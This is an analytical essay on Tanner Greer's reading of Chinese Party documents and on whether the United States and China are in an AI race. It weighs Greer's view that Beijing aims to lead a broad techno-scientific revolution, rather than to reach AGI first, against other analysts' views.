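# Tanner Greer on Whether the United States and China Are in an AI Race

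## Who is Tanner Greer, and what is the dispute about an AI race?

Tanner Greer is an essayist and researcher who has spent years reading Chinese Communist Party documents to work out what China's leaders want. Many American politicians and technology executives say that the United States and China are in an AI race, meaning that the two countries are competing to reach the same advanced AI first and that the winner will gain a decisive advantage. Whether they are right is disputed and depends partly on what the Chinese government is trying to build, which is part of the broader question Greer studies.

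Greer writes long essays on Chinese politics and strategy for his blog, *The Scholar's Stage*, and has also written for Foreign Affairs, Foreign Policy and The New York Times. In November 2022 he launched the Center for Strategic Translation, which finds, translates and annotates Chinese documents for readers who don't know Chinese. He was still its director in July 2024, when the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) made him a non-resident fellow and published *Announcing a New Asia Program Fellow* (2024). His main post is now deputy director of the Open Source Observatory at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank, according to both the 21st Century China Center's profile *Tanner Greer* and FPRI's *Tanner Greer*. The work sounds similar, as CFR set up the Observatory to acquire, digitise and translate Chinese-language material as part of a China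 programme under the scholar Rush Doshi.

### How Greer reads the Party

In *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation* (2022), an essay in the magazine Palladium, Greer explained why he works from documents. In the 1990s and 2000s, foreign scholars could run surveys in China and interview officials. Under Xi Jinping, the archives have closed, officials have stopped giving interviews, and field surveys have become impossible. Scholars can still read what the Party writes for its own members. The Party had some 96 million members in 2022, and its leaders cannot direct that many people without telling them fairly openly what they want. They do this with slogans and set phrases, called *tifa* in Chinese, which they repeat in speeches, regulations and newspapers until every official knows them. At a panel that the Center published as *Understanding China's Establishment*, Greer compared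 this language to American military jargon, which also looks like code to outsiders but has to be clear enough for a 19-year-old Marine to follow.

The Palladium essay gives an example of this kind of reading. Mao Zedong told the Party that "war and revolution" defined the age, so China aided guerrillas abroad and built factories deep inland, where they might survive a world war. In 1984 Deng Xiaoping declared that the great issues were now peace and economic development, a signal to officials to put the economy ahead of the army. The Party debated that judgement in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but kept it. From 2002 its leaders added that the first two decades of the century were a period of "strategic opportunity", when China could grow strong through trade. In October 2022, Xi told the Party Congress that China had entered a period in which opportunities,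 risks and challenges were "concurrent".

Xi's sentence has almost no content on its own. Comparing it with earlier ones, Greer took it to mean that Xi was telling officials they could no longer plan on a peaceful world and easy gains from globalisation. He added that the full meaning would become clear only as lower officials turned the phrase into policy.

In *Parsing China*, an interview with City Journal, Greer ranked Chinese political texts by authority, with the documents of Party congresses at the top. Essays by Politburo members, editorials in the army's newspaper and teaching materials for Party schools rank a level or two lower. More authoritative documents tend to use more guarded language, so he also reads academics who have Party ties but hold no office. They can write more plainly because nobody in China will mistake their views for policy. One such essay is weak evidence, but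 when the same theme recurs in dozens of them, he takes this as a sign of consensus among intellectuals, though not of a decision by the leadership.

Howard Wang, a China analyst at the research organisation RAND, supports the approach in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). Wang writes that leaders argue over a phrase internally and release it once they at least appear to agree. Officials then repeat it word for word to show loyalty, so a break in the repetition can be a sign of disagreement. Wang also warns against the common mistake of drawing political conclusions from how often a word appears in a single speech. Analysts need to know who issued a phrase, where it appears in the document and what it replaced.

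The main strength of this kind of evidence is that it shows what leaders tell their own officials. Misleading officials is riskier than falsely reassuring foreigners, because officials may carry out the instructions they are given.

But officials and citizens are targets of propaganda too, and scholars who read similar material disagree about what it shows. In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and concluded that China is a status quo power with limited aims, concerned mostly with its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations. Greer concludes that China's leaders mean to put the country at the front of world science. In *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"* (2026), the political scientist Jamie Gruffydd-Jones objected that data like Kang's show only what China says it wants. He added that even what the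 leaders want their own people to believe may differ from what the leaders themselves believe. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (2026), by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, collects his letter with several others. In one of them, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that Beijing usually attacks America in euphemisms, which a search for the words "the United States" will miss.

The complaint about counting hardly applies to Greer, who compares wordings. Gruffydd-Jones's complaint does apply to him, and the only way to address it is to check leaders' words against their deeds, which Greer tries to do. In *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science* (2024), he described his method as "triangulating" state policies against leaders' statements and ideas in Chinese public debate at the time. In *China and the Future of Science* (2026), the text of a speech to American technologists,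 he used figures on research output, graduates and laboratories as evidence that the leaders mean what they say.

That helps with sincerity but leaves other gaps. An order doesn't prove that anyone obeyed it, and Greer himself starts from the premise that the Party is hard to command. The selection of documents can also mislead. At the Center's panel, Jude Blanchette, a China specialist who ran a rival translation project, warned that any choice of what to translate is subjective and that people dig up single documents to support a story they already hold. Another limit matters particularly for AI, because leaders need slogans to move millions of people but not to run a small secret programme. Party documents are therefore good evidence of the whole system's priorities but poor evidence of anything a few leaders might prefer to keep to themselves.

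### How the race claim took hold in Washington

American fears of losing an AI race go back to 2017, when China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI-policy publication Transformer, traces the idea from that point. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. He reportedly also said that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulation could leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called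 for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, key officials grew more worried about AGI. The belief spread among them that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would hold a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. On that view, restricting chips was a way to stop China from reaching AGI first.

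Donald Trump's administration kept the idea of a race but changed what counted as winning. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025, opens by stating that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Yet several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. That is a contest over diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy rather than its invention. It can justify selling chips to China, whereas the Biden administration's version of the race justified withholding them. People in Washington who agree that there is a race may therefore mean different things by it.

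Companies have found the claim useful. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told residents that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A commercial motive is a reason to scrutinize an argument, but it doesn't make the argument false. Transformer acknowledges that some people who make this one are sincere.

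### Four premises

The race claim is easier to test in pieces. It combines three premises about the world with a fourth about what America should do:

1. Both governments want the same thing, namely AGI and whatever lies beyond it.
2. Arriving first confers a lasting advantage.
3. The two countries are close enough for speed to decide who arrives first.
4. Therefore America must not slow down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest statement of all four in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. His version is more careful than the slogans.

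Aschenbrenner predicts that the Chinese government will come to share the goal of AGI. He expects it to "wake up" as AI revenues climb and software engineers see their work automated, and he thinks America should plan on that assumption. Several specialists on Chinese policy doubt that the two governments are after the same thing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long treated AI as a tool, asking what it can do for economic, political and social goals five years out. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a guest on the 2026 podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, finds it hard to speak of a race when the two sides want such different things from AI. The newsletter ChinaTalk presented the question as a debate between a believer and a sceptic in *An anon asks the question*, and as of early 2025 it judged the sceptic's case stronger.

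The argument for a lasting advantage depends on superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists making a century of military progress in less than ten years. He draws a comparison with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years suffered 292 deaths and Iraq suffered 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. The government makes a milder claim in the opening lines of the Action Plan, as quoted by Asia Times, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem gets to set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits".

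In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what happens after a country wins. If America reaches AGI a year or two early and then lets China catch up, it has won very little. The head start lasts only if the leader uses it to hold the other side back. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and wants the United States to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world from a position of strength, much as it built the nuclear nonproliferation regime. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, rejects this view altogether, arguing that neither country can achieve true dominance in the technology.

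How close the two countries are is a separate question from what they want. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American laboratories were well ahead, but that China had a clear way to catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than America and stealing algorithms from laboratories with poor security. He noted that in the past decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole American system has. ChinaTalk's sceptic countered by comparing a generous valuation of $10 billion for the Chinese company DeepSeek with $300 billion for OpenAI. The believer replied that DeepSeek had shown China could leapfrog as well as follow. Funding is a better measure of effort than of results, so this exchange doesn't settle how large the gap is.

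On policy, Aschenbrenner in effect argues that America should get far enough ahead to be able to slow down. A slowdown is an agreed or unilateral limit on the pace of frontier AI development, up to a full pause. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because each side would fear that the other was about to break out of it and seize the advantage. Instead, he would use part of a long American lead for safety, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment. He worries that a country only two months ahead would not have enough of a lead to do this.

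Critics reply that the United States may create a rival by racing. Gwern remarks that a race is easy to win when only one side is racing, and that America could end up creating the contest it says it wants to avoid. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

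Greer's work bears most directly on the premise that both governments want the same thing, because he studies intentions. He thinks China's leaders are trying to lead a broad techno-scientific revolution, and in 2024 he wrote that AI was only one of many technologies on their list, with no priority over the rest. When he used the word "race" in 2026, he put it in quotation marks and applied it to science as a whole. His work bears less directly on the question of lasting advantage. He reports that the leaders believe disproportionate wealth and power go to the country that leaps first. Reading Party documents can't settle whether they are right, or how far Chinese laboratories trail American ones.

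## What does Greer think China's leaders are trying to achieve?

Greer thinks China's leaders want their country to lead the next industrial revolution and have made this the main purpose of the party-state. He set out the reasoning in 2024, in his essay on Xi's plan for science and in a Foreign Policy article with his colleague Nancy Yu. He stated this view more boldly in his 2026 speech to American technologists.

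In the 2024 essay, Greer tries to explain why Beijing responded to slowing growth and a troubled property market by putting still more effort into factories and laboratories. Most Western analysts thought that the Chinese state already invested too much and that households consumed too little. To Beijing's critics, Greer wrote, the policy looked like cooking an egg with a wrench. He doubted that the Politburo had overlooked something so obvious, so he looked for the beliefs that would make its policy sensible.

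### A party that needs a goal

Greer thinks China's leaders have the aims they do partly because the Communist Party is a Leninist party. Such a party exists to mobilise people towards a single overarching goal, which he calls its telos, and it starts to fall apart without one. He compared it to the bus in the film *Speed*, which will blow up if it drops below 50 miles an hour. The theory comes from the political scientist Ken Jowitt, and Joseph Fewsmith later applied it to China.

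Greer divides the Party's history by its goals. In Mao's early days the goal was to seize power, and once the Party ruled China, it was to wage class struggle at home and abroad. From the 1980s through the 2010s the goal was to get rich. Now, Greer says, it is to lead humanity through what the Party calls a "new round of techno-scientific revolution and industrial transformation", a rare period when new technologies remake the economy and the ranking of powers. He thinks the leaders expect 100 million Party members, 50 million government employees and two million soldiers to direct their work toward this goal.

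A telos is the goal officials are supposed to put first, but not everything they do serves it. Greer allows for this when he says that every cadre served the goal of wealth "in theory, if not always in practice".

The change of goal is also less clear in the Party's formal doctrine than in the speech. The Basic Line, which dates from the 1980s, still makes "economic construction" the central task. Greer concedes this in a footnote and argues that Xi has kept the words but changed their meaning. In 2017 Xi redefined the "principal contradiction", the main problem the Party says it must solve. Under Deng it had been backward production, which made growth essential. Xi changed it to "unbalanced and inadequate development", in effect declaring the old problem solved. In 2022 the Party Congress named a modernised industrial system as the material and technological foundation of China's modernisation,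 and Xi gave innovation the "core position". The 2017 wording could equally have justified more spending on poor regions, so Greer's reading depends heavily on what came afterwards.

### The lesson of the Qing

The new goal rests on a story about modern history, which Greer finds both in Xi's speeches and in Chinese intellectual life. In this story, Britain became the strongest power of the 19th century because it pioneered steam power and the factory. The United States took over in the 20th because it led the second industrial revolution, in electricity, steel and chemicals, and then the computer revolution. China fell behind because the Qing dynasty, which collapsed in 1911, missed its chance. In *Xi Believes China Can Win a Scientific Revolution*, Greer and Yu (2024) quoted Xi telling scientists in 2016 that China had missed technological revolutions "time and again". As a result, Xi said,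 a world power had become a "semi-colonial, semi-feudal country subject to bullying".

Greer draws three premises from this story. The first is that science and technology matter more than anything else to national strength and economic growth. The second is that progress comes in sudden leaps, and disproportionate wealth and power go to whoever leaps first. The third is that the next leap has already begun. The third premise creates the urgency, because a government that accepted only the first two could still fix the property market first.

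Chinese schoolchildren learn the moral as a proverb, "the backward will be beaten", according to the Center for Strategic Translation's glossary entry *New Round of Techno-Scientific Revolution and Industrial Transformation*. The entry also traces the Party's phrase to a 2013 Politburo study session, two years before Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, wrote about a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in Foreign Affairs. Schwab therefore can't have been the source of the phrase, though Greer thinks he influenced how Xi talks about the subject.

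From the 1860s, Qing officials tried to adopt foreign technology by buying warships, building arsenals and sending students abroad, as American Affairs' *Technological Progress in Chinese Political Culture* recounts. By 1890 China had the world's eighth-largest navy. But much of the effort went badly. One arsenal made Remington rifles that cost more than imported ones, and the northern and southern fleets competed for money. In 1894 Japan, which had remade its government as well as its navy, captured or destroyed most of China's best fleet. Many Chinese reformers concluded that they could not adopt foreign machines without also changing China's institutions. After 1911 some went further and hoped science would replace Confucianism as a source of moral authority, as ChinaTalk's *Why Science Dominates China's Political Culture* describes. The Qing's failure is therefore a warning about institutions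 as well as missed inventions, and that bears on whether Xi's plan can work.

This history also makes the present goal look less new. American Affairs holds that every leader from Deng to Xi has treated technological innovation as the key to national power. Greer himself quotes Wang Huning, now the fourth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, who wrote in 1991 that to overtake the Americans China must "surpass them in science and technology". Greer claims that this old ambition, which once served the goal of wealth, has become the goal that all the others serve.

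### What the documents show

Xi made much of this argument in a speech to scientists and engineers on 30 May 2016. In the official English version, *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology* (2021), he warned that a country that failed to respond to change might "miss an entire era". He said that growth through ever more resources, capital and labour was "no longer sustainable". One of the weaknesses he listed was that Chinese technology could explore only 500 metres underground, while the world's best reached 2,500 to 4,000. Xinhua's *President Xi says China faces major science, technology 'bottleneck'* (2016) reported his target of making China a leading power in science and technology by mid-century. Two years later, in *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*, Xi said that China must become "the world's main center of science".

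Greer and Yu saw the ambition turning into policy in the Government Work Report of March 2024. The premier delivers this report every year and lists the government's tasks. In 2023, expanding domestic demand came first. Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024) shows that in 2024 Premier Li Qiang put modernising industry and developing "new quality productive forces" first, science and education second, and domestic demand third. Greer and Yu concluded that the state's central task was now to develop industry and science strong enough to extend the world's technological frontier.

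Xi had introduced the idea of "new quality productive forces" in 2023, meaning growth driven by advanced technology rather than by more labour and capital. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity, which happens when output grows by more than extra workers and machines can explain. Li named raising this productivity as an aim. The Hoover Institution (2025) interprets the policy much as Greer does, describing Xi as gambling that science and technology will overcome China's heavy debt, slowing growth and ageing population.

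The order of an annual list is an unreliable guide to Beijing's central task, however. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Highlights of 2026 Government Work Report* (2026) lists income growth, consumption and investment ahead of new quality productive forces. By the reasoning Greer and Yu applied in 2024, this would mean Beijing had changed its central task within two years, yet that same month Greer published a speech in which he said the opposite. More likely, the order depends on which problem is most pressing that year.

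Five-year plans are better evidence because they set priorities for longer. Greer reports that the Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan ranked a modernised industrial system and scientific self-reliance as the first and second strategic tasks, and that Xi called self-reliance "the most important thing" for high-quality development. The plan itself followed in March 2026 and calls for national spending on research and development to grow by more than 7% a year. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) also discusses the plan as a push from low-end manufacturing into high technology.

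Still, the plan is more modest than Greer's summary of it. He told his audience that China would be the greatest scientific power in history "or bust", while the planners promise more fields in which China "runs alongside or leads the world". Greer explains the difference by saying that planners have to cut grand ambitions down to what can be done in five years.

Another, plainer explanation is that Beijing wants to stop depending on countries that might cut it off. RAND (2026) describes industrial policy under Xi as more centralised and more closely linked to security. In October 2022 the Party appointed five scientists to the 24-member Politburo, and Chatham House's *China's new scientists* (2023) takes this as a sign of Xi's determination to make China self-reliant and resilient to shocks from abroad. Greer wrote in 2024 that the technology war with America had made science a higher priority.

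For now, wanting security and wanting to lead a technological revolution justify the same budgets. But a government that only wanted security could relax once it made its own chips, while one that wanted to lead the revolution would keep going. Xi's talk of making China the world's main centre of science is hard to explain by security alone, and it began before the Biden administration restricted advanced chips.

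### The view from a state security think tank

Greer found the same theory of history in an unexpected source, a 2021 book on national security and the rise and fall of great powers. Its publisher, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), is a think tank attached to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. Greer's team at the Center for Strategic Translation translated a chapter as *General Laws of the Rise of Great Powers*. The CICIR analysts credit British and American supremacy partly to leadership of the first and second industrial revolutions. They write that China made a third of the world's finished goods in 1750 and that Britain overtook it around 1860. They argue that a late developer can catch up by copying but needs revolutionary innovations of its own to become the dominant power.

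Greer thought it remarkable that intelligence analysts would explain national power by productivity, and his team's introduction noted how little they said about military strategy, alliances or espionage. But this overstates the analysts' focus on productivity. They call population, territory and natural resources the "most fundamental" factors, and they spend a whole section on choosing the right friends. They cite Argentina as a warning, because in 1944 it aligned itself with a declining Britain instead of a rising America. The translator, Dylan Levi King, put resources, territory and population first in his summary of the chapter, and described technology as something that can level the playing field.

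The chapter does support a weaker version of Greer's claim. China already has a large population and territory, so technology is the obvious thing for its leaders to improve. Even the section on friends describes them largely as sources of trade, investment and know-how.

Another text that the Center translated supports the same conclusion. The Center for Strategic Translation's *China's Composite National Strength in 2049* introduces a 2020 book by Yi Changliang, who runs the editorial board of a journal under the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministry that coordinates economic policy. Yi scored the overall strength of countries with a formula that combines economic, military and technological power with diplomatic influence and strategic skill. America scored 200 in 2010 and China 43. Yi's forecast for 2049 is 433 against 240. The translators doubt the scientific value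 of these numbers, but they were interested in Yi's explanation for the remaining gap, that Chinese industry imitates more than it innovates. Yi's remedies include abolishing tenure for university professors, so that they have to compete for their jobs.

CICIR doesn't speak for the whole Chinese system, as Greer says, and neither does Yi. Greer's own Center chose both texts, so they show that people close to the government hold this view but not how many do.

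### How far has Chinese science come?

To back up his claim about the leaders' intentions, Greer drew in the 2026 speech on three rankings of institutions by their research papers.

The version of the Leiden Ranking that Greer chose orders universities by how many of their papers are among the 10% most cited. He said that six of the top ten were American in 2005. His footnote, however, gives the period as 2006 to 2009 and names six American universities that have since dropped out, which would make seven with Harvard. Today Harvard is the only American university still in the top ten, in third place. Zhejiang University is first, and eight of the ten are Chinese.

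Greer compared fields using the Nature Index, which counts papers in a selected list of leading journals. Chinese institutions took all of the top 25 places in chemistry, 19 of the top 20 in the geosciences and 18 of the top 25 in the physical sciences. They took three of the top ten in the biosciences, where he says Americans still lead.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) tracks highly cited research in 74 advanced technologies, including work from national laboratories and private institutions. Greer says that in 66 of them, most of the ten leading institutions are Chinese. In drone operations and undersea communications, all ten are Chinese, and in nuclear engineering, seven are.

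He added that China produces seven times as many engineering graduates a year as America and almost twice as many PhDs in science and technology, and that local governments that used to compete to build roads now spend heavily on laboratories. The Economist gave a similarly high assessment of Chinese science in *China has become a scientific superpower* (2024).

Greer acknowledged that the rankings leave out classified work and private companies' trade secrets. He also acknowledged that Chinese scientists are under intense pressure to publish, and that some join citation cartels, whose members cite one another to raise their scores. A footnote adds that the Leiden table measures volume, and that rankings by the proportion of a university's papers that are highly cited are "far friendlier to the United States". But Greer thinks the trend matters more than the current level, and he said that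 anyone who dwells on these flaws has "lost the thread". He said people make the same mistake with AI when they list the faults of each new model and forget what models could do four years earlier.

That is a good answer to any flaw that stays the same over time. If a fixed share of Chinese citations had always been worthless, China's climb would still be real. But if a flaw has grown, as it would have if citation cartels spread over the past 20 years, it accounts for some of the climb. The rankings may also increasingly undercount American science. An article in UnHerd attributes Stanford's fall from the Nature Index's top ten in 2024 to researchers working at start-ups such as OpenAI instead of in universities. If that is right, the rankings have been missing some of the best American work while counting more Chinese work. The trend also doesn't answer the objection about volume, because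 it shows that China now produces an enormous amount of influential research, but not that a typical Chinese paper is as good as a typical American one.

His examples from industry are more persuasive because they don't depend on citation counts, which can be inflated. Chinese researchers began to dominate battery science more than a decade ago, and China now makes 80% of the world's battery cells. Chinese firms buy more factory robots than the rest of the world combined. China has 102 nuclear reactors running or under construction, up from fewer than 30 fifteen years ago, and Greer says it is the only place where the unit cost of building them fell over the past decade. These examples make it hard to conclude that the research is hollow, although Greer chose the industries, and subsidies or a huge home market might explain both the papers and the factories.

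Xi sounds less satisfied with China's progress than Greer does. In 2016 he complained that China was weak in original innovation. He was still warning of the same weakness in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference* (Xi 2024), after most of the rise that Greer describes.

The figures are also weak evidence that the Party's goal has changed. Greer says its purpose through the 2010s was to get rich, yet Chinese researchers were already taking over battery science by then. The figures show that China has been committed to science for a long time, which fits the continuity American Affairs describes at least as well as it fits a new goal under Xi.

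### Two bets and a Soviet warning

Greer and Yu ended their 2024 article by saying that Beijing was betting both that the world is on the verge of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution and that China will lead it.

Greer was unsure about both. Chinese intellectuals say that such revolutions come about once a century, and he thought the digital one changed life much less than people suppose. He also doubted that AI would do more unless it led to advances in fields such as energy and materials. Even a real revolution might not benefit the country that starts it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss a rival theory in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in which the outcome of competition between great powers depends on diffusion, or how widely each country adopts new technology. If Ding is right, China could make the discoveries and still lose ground to a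 country that put them to wider use.

To judge whether China can lead, Greer looked at earlier communist governments that had tried something similar. He described two kinds of failure on a 2024 German Marshall Fund podcast, *Xi Jinping and China's Techno-Industrial Drive*, and published part of the transcript in *More on Xi Jinping's Industrial Drive + London Meet Up*. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, East Germany, Poland and other Eastern Bloc countries borrowed heavily to become centres of modern manufacturing. The investments didn't pay off, the governments had to impose austerity to service their debts, and public anger helped bring them down.

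The Soviet Union made a different mistake. Its leaders also spoke of a techno-scientific revolution in much the same words as the Chinese Party, and they hoped to lead the world in computing but struggled to do so. Greer cited economists who think the hope itself did damage, because it gave conservatives under Leonid Brezhnev a reason to put off painful reforms, since new technology was supposed to restore growth soon.

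Greer thought China could repeat the Soviet mistake. Its leaders might neglect the property bubble and weak consumer demand because they expected technology to solve these problems, and find both worse if it didn't. He rarely saw Chinese analysts study countries that had tried to lead a scientific revolution and failed. The Party has studied the Soviet collapse obsessively, but Xi's preferred explanation is that Soviet party members grew corrupt and stopped believing. The CICIR analysts also list the ruling party's loss of authority among the most important causes.

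The Soviet comparison is more convincing about postponed reform than about technology. The Eastern Bloc's new products couldn't compete with those of East Asia or the West, whereas China led the world in sales of electric vehicles by 2024. But if the order of the 2026 work report reflects Beijing's priorities, the government has not entirely put off dealing with weak demand.

By 2026 Greer was saying less about failure. He told the technologists that he had no time to discuss whether the bet would succeed, and added that China's scientists and laboratories would still be there if Xi died of a stroke the next day. That may well be true, but Xi has promised more than good laboratories, and he is counting on them to restore China's growth. The Soviet economy failed even though the country had plenty of scientists.

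## Is China racing to build advanced AI?

When Greer read speeches by China's leaders in 2024, he found that they mentioned AI as one of many promising technologies, along with materials science, genetics and plant breeding, neuroscience, quantum computing, green energy and aerospace engineering. Xi ranked none of them above the rest. If China's leaders were racing America to AGI, they would probably talk about AI more than about other technologies.

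Xi was talking about a new techno-scientific revolution years before ChatGPT made AI fashionable, so excitement about chatbots can't explain the policy. Greer also didn't think new inventions were the main reason for the 2024 push.

Greer was writing about 18 months after ChatGPT came out. By then China's leaders had had time to make AI a higher priority, and on his reading they had not. More than two years have passed since, so his finding needs checking against what they say now.

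### A long wait for the result

American strategists were arguing over whether China would be ready for war by 2027. The answer affected, for example, whether the US Navy could safely cut ships now and buy better ones later. Greer reasoned that if senior Chinese officials shared the theory of national power in the CICIR book, they must be working to a longer schedule, because China could not dominate technology by 2027 and would not know for years whether it was leading the revolution. He added that China's plan would work best if those years were peaceful.

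The race Aschenbrenner describes is much shorter, because he thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. Greer doesn't make the comparison himself, but his account implies that Beijing can tolerate falling a year behind in one technology if it is gaining in others. In 2016 Xi aimed to make China a leading power in science and technology by the middle of the century. By his 2024 speech to the nationwide science conference, he had brought the date forward to 2035, which is still years away.

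The long schedule is an inference, however, and Greer stated it conditionally. Xi's new date also suggests some impatience, and leaders who believe that those who leap first gain the most have a reason to hurry even when the goal is far off.

In his 2026 speech, Greer does treat China and America as competitors. He asked his audience what it would take "for America to come back in this 'race?'" The quotation marks suggest some discomfort with the word, but the question implies that America has fallen behind in something worth winning. He was talking about science as a whole and hardly mentioned AI, apart from the comparison with AI models' rapid progress and a statistic that China produces two and a half times as many undergraduates with AI research experience as America.

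### Greer's own doubts about AI

Greer is also sceptical about how much AI will change the economy. This is his own view, not one he found in Party documents, so he could be wrong about AI and still be right about what Beijing wants.

Greer set out his test for a revolutionary technology in *Has Technological Progress Stalled?*, an essay published in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. It relies on Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy and technology who traces most of modern life to inventions made between 1867 and 1914, such as electric motors, reinforced concrete and synthetic ammonia. In Smil's thought experiment, the electric system of 1900 would have baffled the best engineers of 1800, but Thomas Edison would have recognised nearly all the main parts of the late 20th-century grid.

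Greer concluded that another boom on that scale would require new materials, new ways to move things or new sources of energy. He argued that computers only organise and fine-tune existing production, so he was "bearish" on the long-run economic impact of supercomputers. He had more hope for nanotechnology and bioengineered materials, though he admitted he lacked the technical knowledge to say how close they were.

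He based his doubts about AI in 2024 on this test. To match the industrial revolution, he thought, AI would have to lead to something like a synthetic spider silk that could replace the steel in skyscrapers. AI might make that possible, he wrote, but most people who predict its economic effects prefer to talk about other things.

Calvin McCarter, who writes a newsletter on Substack, accepted the test but was more optimistic that AI would pass it. In a comment on the Substack edition of Scholar's Stage, he argued that AI was the most likely route to such physical advances because they depend on better models of complex physical systems, which only AI can provide. He also thought China and America were fairly evenly matched in using AI this way. He defended both claims at greater length in *On AI, biology, and China's prospects*.

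McCarter's "only" is hard to defend as a general rule, since engineers developed steel alloys and nuclear reactors without AI. Producing a new silk by the ton also takes much more than designing it. But Greer's test has a weakness too, because if AI made every laboratory faster, it would fail the test until the new materials arrived, even if it had done the most to produce them.

If McCarter is right, a government that wanted to lead in materials, genetics and energy would have good reason to put AI first, as the means to all the others. A leader could therefore make AI the top priority without giving up the wider goal that Greer describes, though this doesn't show that Beijing has done so.

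Greer neither repeated nor withdrew his doubts in the 2026 speech.

### What Xi said in July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he recalled how steam engines, electricity and the internet had each remade work and life. He called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and a "rare, historic opportunity" to be seized. In 2016, in a passage that Greer quoted, Xi had used almost the same words about technological revolutions in general, rather than AI alone, when he spoke of countries seizing the "rare opportunity" they offered.

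This suggests that AI has risen in the leaders' thinking since Greer's essay. It is weak evidence of how much it has risen, because a speech opening an AI conference would emphasize AI anyway, and many of Xi's listeners were foreigners. By Greer's ranking of Chinese texts, the Party's guidance for the Five-Year Plan counts for more, and neither of the top two tasks in that guidance is specifically about AI. Xi also still described AI as part of a wider "new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation".

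In the speech, Xi said he wanted AI to improve traditional industries and help new ones grow, so that "all sectors and businesses can benefit". He praised AI Plus, the government's programme for using AI across the economy, and said the core industries of what he called the smart economy were worth at least 1 trillion yuan. He wanted AI to be a "trusted tool" that always stays under human control. He also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", so he evidently expects more from AI than from ordinary software. But none of his four principles was about reaching AGI.

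Xi told his guests that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". A leader who was secretly racing might say the same, so this line is poor evidence of his aims. His emphasis on applications is better evidence because it matches a policy that officials have to carry out at home. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* describes the strategy as "diffusion-forward", emphasizing how quickly industry can build AI into production.

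### One race or several?

Brookings analyst Kyle Chan told a U.S. House committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026). Two months later, on the podcast episode *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that they expect AI to transform the economy and want it in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, much as they once wanted computers and the internet everywhere. He said some founders talk about AGI, but it mostly isn't their overriding goal.

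In Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races*, an essay published in March 2026, Chan argued that Chinese developers are competing along other lines: efficiency, adoption and physical integration, which means putting AI into machines such as robots. Chan expects China to innovate faster than America in physical integration because it has the world's strongest supply chain for robot parts and the largest manufacturing industry in which to use robots. Working robots also collect data that companies can use to train better ones.

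Chan's view supports Greer's claim that Beijing is not sprinting towards AGI, but they differ on how much AI matters to China's leaders. Greer says the leaders saw AI in 2024 as one promising technology among many, whereas Chan says they now want AI "everywhere all the time". Xi's speech fits Chan's description better.

R. David Edelman of MIT, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, appeared on the same podcast and came closer to saying that Beijing is racing. He agreed with Chan that the word "race" is too simple. But he thought racing was "more baked into the dynamic in China" than in America, where he thought people used the idea more to justify policies after the fact. Even so, he said American laboratories were "chasing the prize" while the Chinese government and its laboratories were pursuing applications.

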